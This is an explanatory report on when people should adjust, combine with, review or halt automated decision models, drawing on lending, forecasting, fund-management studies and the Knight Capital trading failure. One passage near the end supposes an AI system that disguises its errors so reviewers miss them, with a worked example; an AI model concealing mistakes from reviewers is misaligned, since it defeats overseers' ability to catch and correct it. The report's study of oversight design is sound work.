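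Critics accept that managers' best ideas beat their other holdings but dispute the advice to hold only those ideas. Owen Lamont, in *Concentrated portfolio managers*, calls the results "solid" but points out that they come from diversified portfolios. A manager's best idea beat the other 99 holdings, but nobody tested what would happen if the manager sold those 99. Lamont cites three studies of mutual funds that found concentration hurt performance, and warns that famous concentrated investors are the survivors of a much larger group. Institutional Investor's *Are Best Ideas Portfolios Really the Antidote for Active Managers* reports a study by two investment consultancies that also found that best-ideas portfolios are no cure-all.

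Acadian's *Concentrated Equity* (2024) used 2,839 US stock strategies from 2013 to 2023 to test the advice to concentrate. The most concentrated tenth typically held 25 stocks and the broadest tenth 300. Before fees and relative to their benchmarks, concentrated strategies did not earn higher returns than broader ones. They made up 17% of the best performers but 20% of the worst, as one would expect if they simply took more risk. They did better only from the late 2010s to mid-2021, when expensive growth stocks were booming. Acadian is a systematic manager and gains if investors distrust concentrated stock pickers, but the paper's sample is broad and includes strategies that closed.

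The two sets of results are compatible. A manager's position sizes can show which ideas are best even if holding only those ideas would not work. Buying larger positions would push up prices, especially in the hard-to-trade shares where best ideas perform best. The managers who choose to run concentrated funds may also differ from those whose best ideas Antón and colleagues studied.

### Recognizing a good decision in advance

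Evidence on purchases, sales and position sizes suggests that managers decide best when they have chosen to study a company closely. A trade's unpredictability is a less reliable sign of a good decision, but it partly overlaps with the other signs. The model was least accurate for large positions and for companies whose earnings had surprised analysts, while managers did best with their boldest positions and sold better on earnings days. These patterns come from different funds and periods, so they only suggest an overlap.

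A manager or reviewer can check most of these signs before the trade. They know whether it is a purchase or a sale, how large the position is and whether the company has just reported results. They could also test whether a model would have predicted the decision.

These results don't identify individual winners. If the unexplained part of its return has a volatility of 30%, a best idea with an expected alpha of 0.37% a month, or 4.4% a year, has about a 56% chance of a positive alpha over a year. By the formula for ruling out luck, a manager who always held one such idea would need about 180 years to show that the ideas were good. The researchers could detect the pattern only across hundreds of managers, and it helped that 72% of the best ideas belonged to only one manager at the time.

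A better test of unpredicted trades would combine the two trading studies' methods. Researchers would record the model's prediction before each trade, separate purchases from sales, and compare each unpredicted trade with a random alternative from the same portfolio. If unpredicted purchases added value but unpredicted sales did not, that would explain why the gap between funds is much smaller than the gap between shares.

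The signs may also become less useful once managers know that investors watch for them. Cohen and colleagues expect some managers would disguise predictable trading if their pay depended on it, and the easiest disguise is to add trades with no purpose. Position size is harder to fake, because enlarging a position without believing in it puts the fund's return at risk.

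## What happens when people adjust, combine or stop a model?

People have improved a model's decisions when they knew something specific that the model did not, but have made them worse when they tinkered or had goals of their own. Mutual funds whose portfolios agree with machine learning forecasts have earned more than other funds, but better managers may have adopted the technology first. Stopping a faulty model takes no forecasting skill, yet Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its staff could not stop one quickly.

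Adjusting means changing one of a model's outputs, such as the size of a loan. Combining means basing a decision on both the model's output and a person's own view. Stopping means switching the model off, regardless of its output.

### Lenders with a slider

Companies often let business customers pay for goods a month or two later. This is called trade credit, and it makes the seller a lender. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when such lenders can change a model's recommendations. They worked with Credit2B, a firm whose neural network scores companies from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to pay on time. Credit2B uses the score to recommend a credit line, the most that a customer should owe.

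On November 30, 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of 428 lenders a slider, initially set at the recommended credit line, that they could drag up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommended figure. The 428 lenders together had almost 500,000 customers, and neither group knew about the experiment. Many lenders needed Credit2B's report to get a loan approved, and moving the slider changed the report, so the slider made it easier to depart from the model.

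The researchers measured the slider's effect as

(change among lenders with the slider) − (change among lenders without it)

which removes anything that affected both groups, such as the end of the year.

Lenders used the slider a great deal. Before the experiment, the amount they lent differed from the recommendation by about 51% on average. That gap grew by 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider than among those without it, or by 13 points more in the strictest comparison, between loans to the same customer in the same month. Total lending did not change measurably. Lenders made many small cuts and a few much larger increases, and moved credit from the customers the model rated safest toward some it rated lower.

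The next table shows the effects over the following two months. The first column is the effect on the share of loans that became overdue, with its standard error in brackets. Costello and colleagues call the overall effect a 13% larger reduction, but the outcome is a share, so the table presents the figures as percentage points. The second column is the effect on customers' credit scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, on a scale of 0 to 100.

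| Customers | Loans becoming overdue | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.0 (4.0) | +2.8 |
| Listed on a stock market | −1.3 (3.8) | +0.4 |
| Private, with social media accounts | −4.5 (5.0) | +1.0 |
| Private, without social media accounts | −17.8 (5.1) | +3.9 |
| With many competing lenders | +24.9 (14.9) | −0.8 |

The lenders improved on the model mainly for private companies with no social media accounts, because little public information exists about them. For companies that were easier to look up, the model alone did about as well. The lenders also seem to have used real knowledge of their customers. They had written a comment about the customer in the past year for 18% of the loans where they departed far from the model, but for only 6% of those where they departed little. One comment reads, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer."

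Adjustments went worse with customers that many lenders were competing for, although that estimate is only 1.7 standard errors from zero. The lenders may have accepted the risk of giving generous credit to win business. Sales orders grew faster at lenders with the slider than at those without it. The paper puts the difference at 68%, but its estimate is a logarithm of 0.679, which corresponds to 97%, and the true figure could be anything from about 3% to 280%. The order data also cover each lender as a whole, so they don't show whether the extra orders came from the customers who received generous credit. If they did, some loans that made money would be counted as mistakes, because the model's only goal was to predict late payment.

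### What the slider experiment tested

Lenders in both groups could already depart from the model, and did so widely. Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, therefore suggests that the slider may have reminded them of this freedom. Sutherland also points out that the slider's effect on departures was nearly three times as large for new customers as for old ones. It should have been larger for old customers if lenders were using knowledge built up over years of dealing with them. Costello and colleagues reply that lenders investigate new customers closely, while the model has little payment history on them, and the data fit both this explanation and Sutherland's.

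The reminder explanation means that the experiment measured the effect of encouraging adjustments, not the difference between allowing and forbidding them. The experiment is still as useful for judging human review, because a firm that sets up a review step also prompts people to think again.

The experiment has other limits. It followed loans for only two months. The researchers did not register their customer groups in advance, although an algorithm later searched for the groups where lenders departed most from the model and found similar ones. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), the published version, reports that the slider's effects were stronger for borrowers without social media accounts and in competitive markets. Given the 2019 figures, a stronger effect in competitive markets is not evidence of better lending there.

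### Soft information and conflicts of interest

Another lending study, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), examined a Chinese small-business lender where an AI model makes a recommendation and a loan officer decides. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. According to a discussant's slides on the paper, the soft information in their written comments included family support, referrals and explanations of a lawsuit or a cash shortage.

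According to the study's slides, people made the company's lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and officers advised by AI made them after that. Comparing profits across the three periods would be a poor test because the first included the start of the pandemic and the economy changed throughout. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing loans within the last period. However, officers may write more about the loans they already understand best.

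Human judgment does not necessarily help in difficult cases. *Rise of the Machines* describes a randomized experiment in car lending, in which loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans approved by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on riskier and more complex ones, while the algorithm's results hardly changed. The gap was wider at approval thresholds where people had the strongest reason to put their own interests first. If a loan is complex but the officer knows nothing that the algorithm doesn't, the complexity only gives the officer more ways to make mistakes.

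### Why small adjustments do harm

The largest body of evidence on adjustments comes from companies that forecast their own sales. In 2009 Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and two co-authors published a study of more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where planners could change the forecasts that software produced. On average, their changes improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Lowering a forecast improved it much more often than raising it did. Upward changes were also more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were optimistic.

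A short calculation shows why size and direction matter. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 1,000 units and the company then sells 1,100, so the model's error is 100. Raising the forecast to 1,050 or 1,150 halves the error. Raising it by more than 200, or lowering it at all, makes it worse. For a model error e and an adjustment a, the reduction in squared error is

e² − (e − a)² = a(2e − a)

Averaged over many adjustments, this becomes

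(2b − 1) × average of a²

where b is the fraction of each adjustment that, on average, turns out to have been justified. Adjustments help only if b is above one half. Planners whose b is 0.4 know something useful, yet they make the forecasts worse because they move them too far.

A company that has measured b from past adjustments can correct for this by applying only that fraction of each new one, which makes the average gain b² × average of a². If b is 0.4, using the adjustments in full loses 0.2 for every unit of a², while using 40% of them gains 0.16. By De Silva and Thesmar's estimates, b for stock analysts is well above one half for one-year forecasts and just below it for two-year forecasts, so using the analysts' departures from the model in full would help at one year and do slight harm at two.

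Small adjustments probably have a low b because planners often make them without a specific reason, perhaps to show that they have looked at the forecast. A large adjustment takes some courage and usually has a cause, such as a lost customer or a promotion that the software has no data on.

Later studies have mostly been less favorable to the planners. Fildes and Goodwin (2021) followed one pharmaceutical company for 15 years and reported that its managers kept spending considerable time overriding the software, although the changes often reduced accuracy. Naghmeh Khosrowabadi, Kai Hoberg and Christina Imdahl (2022) studied planners at a large European retailer who could change an AI system's forecasts. The planners' large increases were frequent and generally inaccurate. Their large cuts were more accurate but rarer, so on average they did not improve the forecasts.

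The strongest of the later studies, published by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha in 2020, is a field experiment at a car-parts retailer. Letting merchants override the software that chose which parts to stock lowered profitability by 5.77%. The overrides raised profits for new products whose sales were still growing, but lowered them for mature and declining products. New products have little sales history, so this resembles the finding that lenders beat a credit model on companies with little public information.

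### Trusting a model too little or too much

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's tendency to abandon a model after they see it make a mistake. In five experiments, participants chose whether to stake their pay on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

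This is a serious problem in investing, where good models are wrong almost half the time. A model that is right on 55% of its calls has a 41% chance of getting at least half of its first 20 wrong, so a manager who judges it on those calls will often drop a model worth keeping.

In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. They cared little about how much they were allowed to change them. A firm can therefore allow only small adjustments, which limits the damage from bad changes and still persuades people to use the model.

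Aversion also affects professionals. In an experiment by Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), auditors with evidence that a client's estimate was wrong proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist.

People can also rely on a model too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI help of varying quality in judging job applications. Those with the better AI spent less time on each application and judged less accurately than those with the weaker AI. Prompting people to question a model can help. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

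A reviewer may need encouragement to trust a model more or to doubt it more, depending on which of them is better at the task. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them helped when people alone were better than the AI, but usually made the results worse when the AI alone was better.

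A person can also be useful without improving the decision. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank whose customers received investment advice either from AI alone or from a banker who used the AI and had the final say. The bankers did not make the advice worse, and their customers followed it more closely, especially for riskier investments, which left them better off. They did so because a human adviser made the advice more appealing, not because they thought it was more accurate.

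### Mutual funds that agree with machine learning

Combining is harder to study than adjusting because outsiders do not see how much a manager relied on a model. Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, infer it from what US stock funds held from 2001 to 2022. They trained a neural network on 235 kinds of public information, including company filings, earnings calls and news, to forecast each share's return over the next quarter. They ranked the shares into ten groups and gave each a signal from −5 for the worst group to +5 for the best. A fund's score is

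sum over all shares of (weight in fund − weight in benchmark) × signal

If a fund holds 3 percentage points more of a top-group share than its benchmark does, and 3 points less of a bottom-group share, it scores 0.03 × 5 + (−0.03) × (−5) = 0.30. The score needed to be in the top fifth of funds rose from about 0.20 in the early 2000s to nearly 0.45 in 2022.

Over the following quarter, the tenth of funds with the highest scores beat the tenth with the lowest by 2.4% to 3.0% a year, after adjusting for risk. About half of that gap comes from the low scorers' poor results. The high scorers' alpha was 1.1% to 1.4% a year before fees. The average fund in the sample charged about 1%, so investors in the high scorers probably kept little of that alpha.

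Hu and colleagues attribute part of the funds' lasting performance to managers who combine machine learning with their own expertise. They reason that a portfolio that mechanically followed such a model could replace more than its whole value in a month, which would be expensive. The high-scoring funds replaced only 57.5% of their portfolios in a year, and they performed well in both calm and volatile markets and across investment styles. The researchers conclude that skilled people must be turning the model's signals into affordable trades.

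That is possible, but the study did not observe anyone doing it. A computer can also follow a model slowly to save on costs. A fund may also score well without using machine learning, because a patient manager who likes cheap, profitable companies will often own the shares that the network rates highly. Value funds had high scores in the early 2000s, when few funds could have run anything like this network.

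The researchers checked their measure against the job histories of fund companies' staff. A 10% rise in the share of employees with AI skills went with a score 0.14 higher. If that means ten percentage points, a rise of about four standard deviations in AI staffing went with a rise of only a fifth of a standard deviation in the score. The link is real but weak. Better evidence for the measure comes from 46 funds that describe themselves as using AI, which scored one standard deviation higher than others of the same style.

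Zhang (2024), in *Do Mutual Funds Benefit from the Adoption of AI Technology?*, measured AI adoption by hiring, using GPT-4 to identify AI jobs in asset management among 5.3 million job advertisements. About 2% of the average company's staff were in AI jobs. From 2017 to 2022, funds from the fifth of the sample with the most AI staff earned 2.89% a year more than those from the fifth with the least. The lead fell to 1.13% after adjusting for four factors. Funds from the companies with the most AI staff held shares in larger companies, which accounts for some of the difference.

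Zhang also found that companies with more AI staff did not replace their fund managers more often, and that their funds did best in shares with a lot of public information. Both findings are consistent with AI giving managers better research tools. But the companies with the highest share of AI staff included AQR, a systematic manager, so part of the lead may come from funds in which people do not make the daily decisions.

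### Do better managers adopt first?

Suppose skilled managers earn one percentage point a year more than others, with or without machine learning, and are the first to use it. Adopters will then appear to gain a point a year from machine learning even if it adds nothing.

Hu and colleagues' results do not rule this out. The funds with high scores already had better past performance, lower fees and less risk. When the researchers control for the previous year's return, fund size, fees, age and turnover, the lead shrinks to about 1.4% a year. A lasting difference in skill could still explain much of the remaining lead, because they compare different funds in the same month, not the same fund before and after it adopted machine learning. When they put both measures of adoption in the same test, a fund's agreement with the network predicted its returns and the company's AI staffing did not. They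 take this to mean that companies also hire AI staff for work unrelated to investing. It could equally mean that owning the right shares raises returns, however a manager came to own them.

Zhang controls for the quality of a company's hiring and for changes of manager, which rules out some versions of the problem. Zhang also uses the Transformer's arrival in 2017 as an outside event that made AI more useful to companies that already had AI staff. The Transformer is the neural network design behind today's language models. The test shows that these companies' funds moved toward shares with more public information, but not that the move raised their returns.

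Two studies of hedge funds come closer to an answer. Chen, Sialm and Xu compare funds run by the same adviser, which removes differences between firms but not between the managers inside them. Sheng's study of ChatGPT outages gives stronger evidence, because an outage takes the tool away from good and bad managers alike. Neither study shows how much of the mutual funds' lead would remain if companies had adopted machine learning at random. Some of that lead probably comes from differences between the companies that adopted it first and the rest.

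### Knight Capital and the 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its systems, SMARS, sent millions of unintended orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes what went wrong. SMARS split customers' orders to buy or sell shares into smaller ones for the exchanges.

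| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a feature of SMARS named Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Programmers move the counter that tells Power Peg when an order is complete, and do not retest the feature |
| From July 27, 2012 | Knight installs new code that reuses Power Peg's on-switch. A technician misses one of the eight servers |
| August 1, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending staff e-mails that mention SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled" |
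| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts filling customers' orders over and over |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The orders stop |

Knight's staff received 97 of the e-mails before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and its staff did not usually read them. Knight also did not require a second technician to check an installation. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event.

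SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

When the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed that limit within the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the growing ones came from.

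Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That switched on the old Power Peg code there too and made the problem worse.

Knight had received a similar warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle SEC charges over the 2012 losses, in the first case under the agency's rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

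None of this required a view on where any share price was going. Staff needed only to know that the system was sending far more orders than customers had placed, and to have the authority to disconnect it before they understood why. The decision is easy to set out. If p is the chance that a system is faulty, L the loss per minute from leaving a faulty system running, and C the cost per minute of switching off a sound one, then switching it off is right when

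p > C / (C + L)

With L at $10 million and C at an assumed $50,000, the threshold is about 0.5%, so Knight should have disconnected SMARS even if the chance of a fault was only one in 200. A computer can apply such a limit in less than a second, so the first halt should be automatic. People are needed to set the limit beforehand, read the warnings that no limit covers, and decide when it is safe to restart.

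Switching off an order router costs little because it leaves no positions to sell. Stopping an investment strategy usually means selling what it holds, so C, the cost of stopping, is much larger and the threshold much higher. This is why closing positions late in August 2007 was so costly for funds whose models were sound.

### When each act helped or harmed

Randomized experiments have tested what happens when people adjust a model, but the fund studies of combining human judgment with models show only correlations. The evidence here for stopping a model is one well-documented failure.

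| Act | Helped when | Did harm when |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting | The person had specific private knowledge, the model had little data on the case, or the change was large and downward | The change was small and had no clear reason, the person was optimistic, or their interests conflicted with the firm's |
| Combining | The person was better than the model at the task, or knew different things | The model was better and people took its place in some decisions, or people stopped checking a model they thought was good |
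| Stopping | The system was malfunctioning and switching it off cost little | The system was sound and stopping meant selling at bad prices, or staff changed a live system before they understood the fault |

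## Which AI decisions should people review?

People should review an automated decision when the model has a fair chance of being wrong, the reviewer is likely to know better and a mistake would have serious consequences. When a model already handles routine decisions well, checking each one can make results worse, because reviewers may overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones. Random audits, automatic limits and the power to halt the system work better for these decisions. The evidence from investment funds only partly supports these conclusions, and it includes almost nothing about value judgments or systems that mislead their reviewers.

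### How far the investment evidence carries over

A fund can learn how every decision turned out, because even a share it sold still has a public price. An employer who rejects an applicant never finds out how well that person would have done the job. This makes investing better than hiring for comparing people with models. But it takes years to tell skill from luck in investing, and even good trading models are wrong almost half the time. Many other AI systems are right far more often, so a reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct.

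Investing is also unusual because funds compete: a fund profits from a fact only until other investors act on it, whereas a doctor's diagnosis is no less accurate because another doctor made it first. Knowledge that earns little in markets, whether a person or a model has it, may be worth much more elsewhere. The experiments on lending and sales forecasting are therefore probably a better guide to other decisions than fund returns are. They also directly tested what happens when people can change a model's output.

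The models in these studies forecast earnings, ranked shares or followed trading rules, and had no aims that a reviewer might obstruct. A system that misled its reviewers would make its most harmful decisions look correct. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of ordinary errors but only 5% of disguised ones, and that one error in ten is disguised. They would catch 45.5% of all errors, so a firm that looked only at the overall rate would have little sign that they were missing nearly all the disguised ones.

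Fund managers and their clients also mostly agree on the goal of more return for the same risk, while people agree less about who should get a scarce hospital bed. A model can forecast the consequences of each choice, but someone still has to decide which consequences matter most, and a fund's record cannot show who makes that decision well. Even the lenders who used Credit2B's model may have wanted to win sales as well as avoid late payment.

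### When a reviewer's intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when organizations should trust professionals' intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Klein had studied how firefighters and other experts make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition.

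For a person's intuition to be reliable, the environment must offer valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns seem to meet both conditions. Researchers found that these nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first the nurses could not explain how.

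Kahneman and Klein considered individual share prices almost unpredictable, because the price would already reflect any useful public information. The fund studies are slightly more favorable to managers, whose purchases beat their other holdings by about one percentage point over a year. But a difference that small takes thousands of trades to detect, so a manager can hardly learn from experience which cues produced it.

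Professionals may also be skilled at one part of their job and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Their example is a financial analyst who can judge whether a company will succeed but not whether its shares are cheap. This fits the evidence that analysts forecast next year's earnings well but set target prices too high. A firm should therefore test reviewers on the same kind of decision they will review, and not rely on their seniority.

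Reviewing decisions can spoil the feedback that people need to learn. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had strong intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A loan officer who rejects a loan that the model approved creates a milder version of this problem, because nobody learns whether the borrower would have repaid. The lender could find out by granting a small random share of the rejected loans anyway.

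A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to when they should intervene. Kahneman and Klein found that people often feel confident because their story is consistent, even when the evidence for it is weak. Asking reviewers what they know that the model does not is a better guide.

Kahneman and Klein expected algorithms to beat people when cues are too weak for people to find or use consistently, and when cues are so reliable that people fail only when their attention lapses. They cite a pooled analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which algorithms did better in 63, people did better in 8 and neither had a clear lead in 65.

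An algorithm needs a reliable list of relevant variables, a measurable outcome, many similar past cases, enough benefit to justify its cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change. People can use these requirements to decide which AI decisions to review, since a model is more likely to be wrong when one of them is missing. Today's language models depend less on a hand-picked list of variables than the algorithms of 2009 did, but people still need a measurable outcome to tell how often the models are right.

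Kahneman and Klein agreed that people must keep supervising the algorithms that replace them. They also warned that operators become more passive and less alert when an algorithm is in charge, a tendency known as automation bias.

### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, an arrangement close to human review.

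The table gives Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A g of −0.23 means the pair did worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, when choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
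| Same, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, when the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, when the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One set of experiments shows why it matters whether people or the AI are more accurate alone. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so adding a person gave worse results than using the AI alone. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, better than either did alone.

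If the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The pair came close to that limit only on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

The comparison is slightly biased against the pairs, because the researchers picked the better performer, person or AI, after seeing the scores, and the higher score is probably partly luck. If the person and the AI were equally good and each average had a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations, about what 50 participants would give, this selection would lower g by about 0.08. That is too small to explain the whole loss.

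In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results also included the AI alone, and in those, the pair did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the studies hardly overlap with those of 2024, so the agreement between the two analyses is good evidence that the pattern is real.

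In an exploratory comparison, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but other features of those experiments may explain the difference. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis planned such a division, too few to tell whether the division itself helped. The analysis also found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to how the pair compared with the better of the person or the AI alone.

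These averages do not cover every kind of review. In the bird and hotel tasks, people judged the same material as the AI. A lender who has heard that a customer lost its largest buyer has information the model lacks and can use it to improve the model's decisions, even if the model is better on average.

### What a review is worth

A simple formula combines the chance of fixing a mistake with the risk of making one:

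value of review = p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M − c

Here p is the chance that the model's decision is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer fixes a wrong decision, and L is the loss avoided by fixing it. The chance that the reviewer overturns a correct decision is f, and M is the resulting loss. Each review also costs c, mostly for the reviewer's time.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

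| | Routine case | Unusual case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the model is wrong (p) | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Chance the reviewer fixes it (d) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Loss avoided (L) | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of overturning a correct decision (f) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Cost of doing so (M) | $400 | $4,000 |
| Cost of the review (c) | $5 | $50 |
| Value of review | −$14.60 | +$650 |

In the routine case, the reviewer saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = $10 by catching errors and loses an average of 0.98 × 0.05 × 400 = $19.60 by overturning correct decisions. The review would lose money even without the $5 for the reviewer's time. In the unusual case, the reviewer is worse at catching errors and twice as likely to overturn a correct decision, but the review is still worth $650 because the model is often wrong and its errors are expensive.

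A firm can also look at its overrides, since the fraction that were right is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

In the routine case, 17% of overrides are correct, compared with 57% in the unusual one. A manager who sees that reviewers fixed half of the model's routine errors might be pleased and not notice that five out of six routine overrides were mistakes.

Solving for the error rate at which review breaks even gives

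p = (f × M + c) / (d × L + f × M)

which is about 5% for the routine case and 10% for the unusual one. If a better model cut the error rate in the unusual case from 25% to 10%, the same review would lose $10. A firm should therefore recalculate after each change of model, as a review that paid last year may no longer do so.

The routine review would also break even if reviewers wrongly overturned about 1.3% of correct decisions instead of 5%. Requiring a specific written reason for each override might lower the rate that far. It would also stop some good overrides, so the firm would have to measure both effects.

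A firm can estimate p by checking a random sample of the model's decisions. It can estimate d and f by mixing past cases with known answers into reviewers' normal work. The most direct test is to skip the review for a random group of cases and compare the results, much as Credit2B compared lenders with and without a slider.

### Where review pays

The volume of decisions matters because reviewers have limited time. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 decisions a day, 100 of them unusual and the rest routine, with the values in the table. Reviewing everything would lose about $79,500 a day (9,900 × $14.60 − 100 × $650), while reviewing only the unusual decisions would gain $65,000. Even an imperfect filter that found 80 of the 100 unusual decisions and wrongly flagged 2% of the routine ones would gain about $49,000.

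This assumes that reviewers work as well when they have more to review. If they hurry, d falls. If they start approving everything, d and f both fall toward zero, and the firm still pays c but gets almost no benefit.

Models make more errors on novel cases because they have seen few like them, but people may not do better, since they have seen few as well. People improved on models for new car parts and obscure private companies but did worse on complex car loans, so novelty is a reason for human review only if the reviewer knows something relevant. Fund managers' trades that a model could not predict earned only slightly more than their other trades.

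The case for review is weaker for long-range forecasts. Analysts no longer had a lead over models when forecasting two years ahead, which suggests a low d and a high f for distant outcomes. The firm would also have to wait years to find out whether its reviewers were helping. People can still check the parts of a long-range forecast they can judge now, such as whether the model used the right company's accounts or assumed that a contract the customer had canceled would continue.

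The case for reviewing individual decisions is strongest when reviewers have soft information, because it raises d without necessarily raising f. The trade lenders' written comments about their customers suggest that a firm could let reviewers override the model only when they can name a fact missing from its data or show that it misinterpreted one.

An abrupt change raises the error rate for thousands of decisions at once. If p in the routine case jumped from 2% to 20%, reviewing each decision would go from losing $14.60 to gaining $79. But few firms keep enough reviewers idle to check 10,000 decisions a day, and the reviewers would be fixing the same mistake repeatedly. It is cheaper for one person to notice the pattern and for the firm to pause or correct the model. Noticing a regime shift, forecasting what comes next and cutting risk are separate jobs, so the person who notices the shift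 need not make the new forecasts.

### Four ways to review

People can review decisions one at a time, but they can also check samples, respond to alarms or stop the system.

| Method | What people do | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | Check each decision before it takes effect | Rare, costly decisions where reviewers have soft information | Reviewers tire, overturn correct decisions or stop checking |
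| Random audit | Check a random sample, usually afterward | Large numbers of similar decisions | Comes too late for most individual mistakes |
| Preset trigger | Check any decision that crosses a limit | Dangers that someone foresaw, such as a huge order | Misses dangers that nobody foresaw |
| Power to halt | Stop the whole system | Malfunctions and abrupt changes | Someone has to notice in time, and stopping may be expensive |

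Random audits are cheap because the sample needed does not grow with the number of decisions. If 300 randomly chosen decisions contain no errors, the firm can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, whether the system made 10,000 decisions or ten million. Regular audits also reveal changes in the error rate. If it rose from 2% to 6%, the expected number of errors in a weekly sample of 200 would rise from four to 12, an increase of about four standard deviations, which is too large to attribute to chance. At $5 per check, the sample would cost $1,000, compared with $50,000 for checking 10,000 decisions.

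Auditors have to sample decisions at random. If they choose decisions that look suspicious, they will find more errors, but they won't learn how common errors are. An audit is also likely to miss rare disasters. An error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions has a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 200.

Triggers are better for rare, expensive errors if someone can describe them beforehand. A lender might require a person's approval for any loan over $1 million, or for any applicant whose income is outside the range in the model's training data. The trigger has to act on the system as well as inform people, which Knight Capital's limit did not do.

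The power to halt is for problems that affect every decision. Whoever holds it should know in advance how much stopping would cost.

A firm can use all four methods on one system. A bank might let its model decide most loans, send the largest to a loan officer, audit 200 of the rest each week, and allow its risk manager to suspend the model if errors rise sharply. When auditors find a new kind of error, the bank can add a trigger for it.

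### Algorithms that choose what people review

A simple way to decide which cases go to people is to use the model's own confidence, for example by sending a person every case where the model gives itself less than a 70% chance of being right. This ignores whether the person would do any better. "Learning to defer" is a family of methods in which an algorithm also estimates how well the person would do on each case. It sends them the case when

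person's chance of being right − model's chance of being right > k

where k is the cost of asking the person, as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. In this invented example, k is 0.05.

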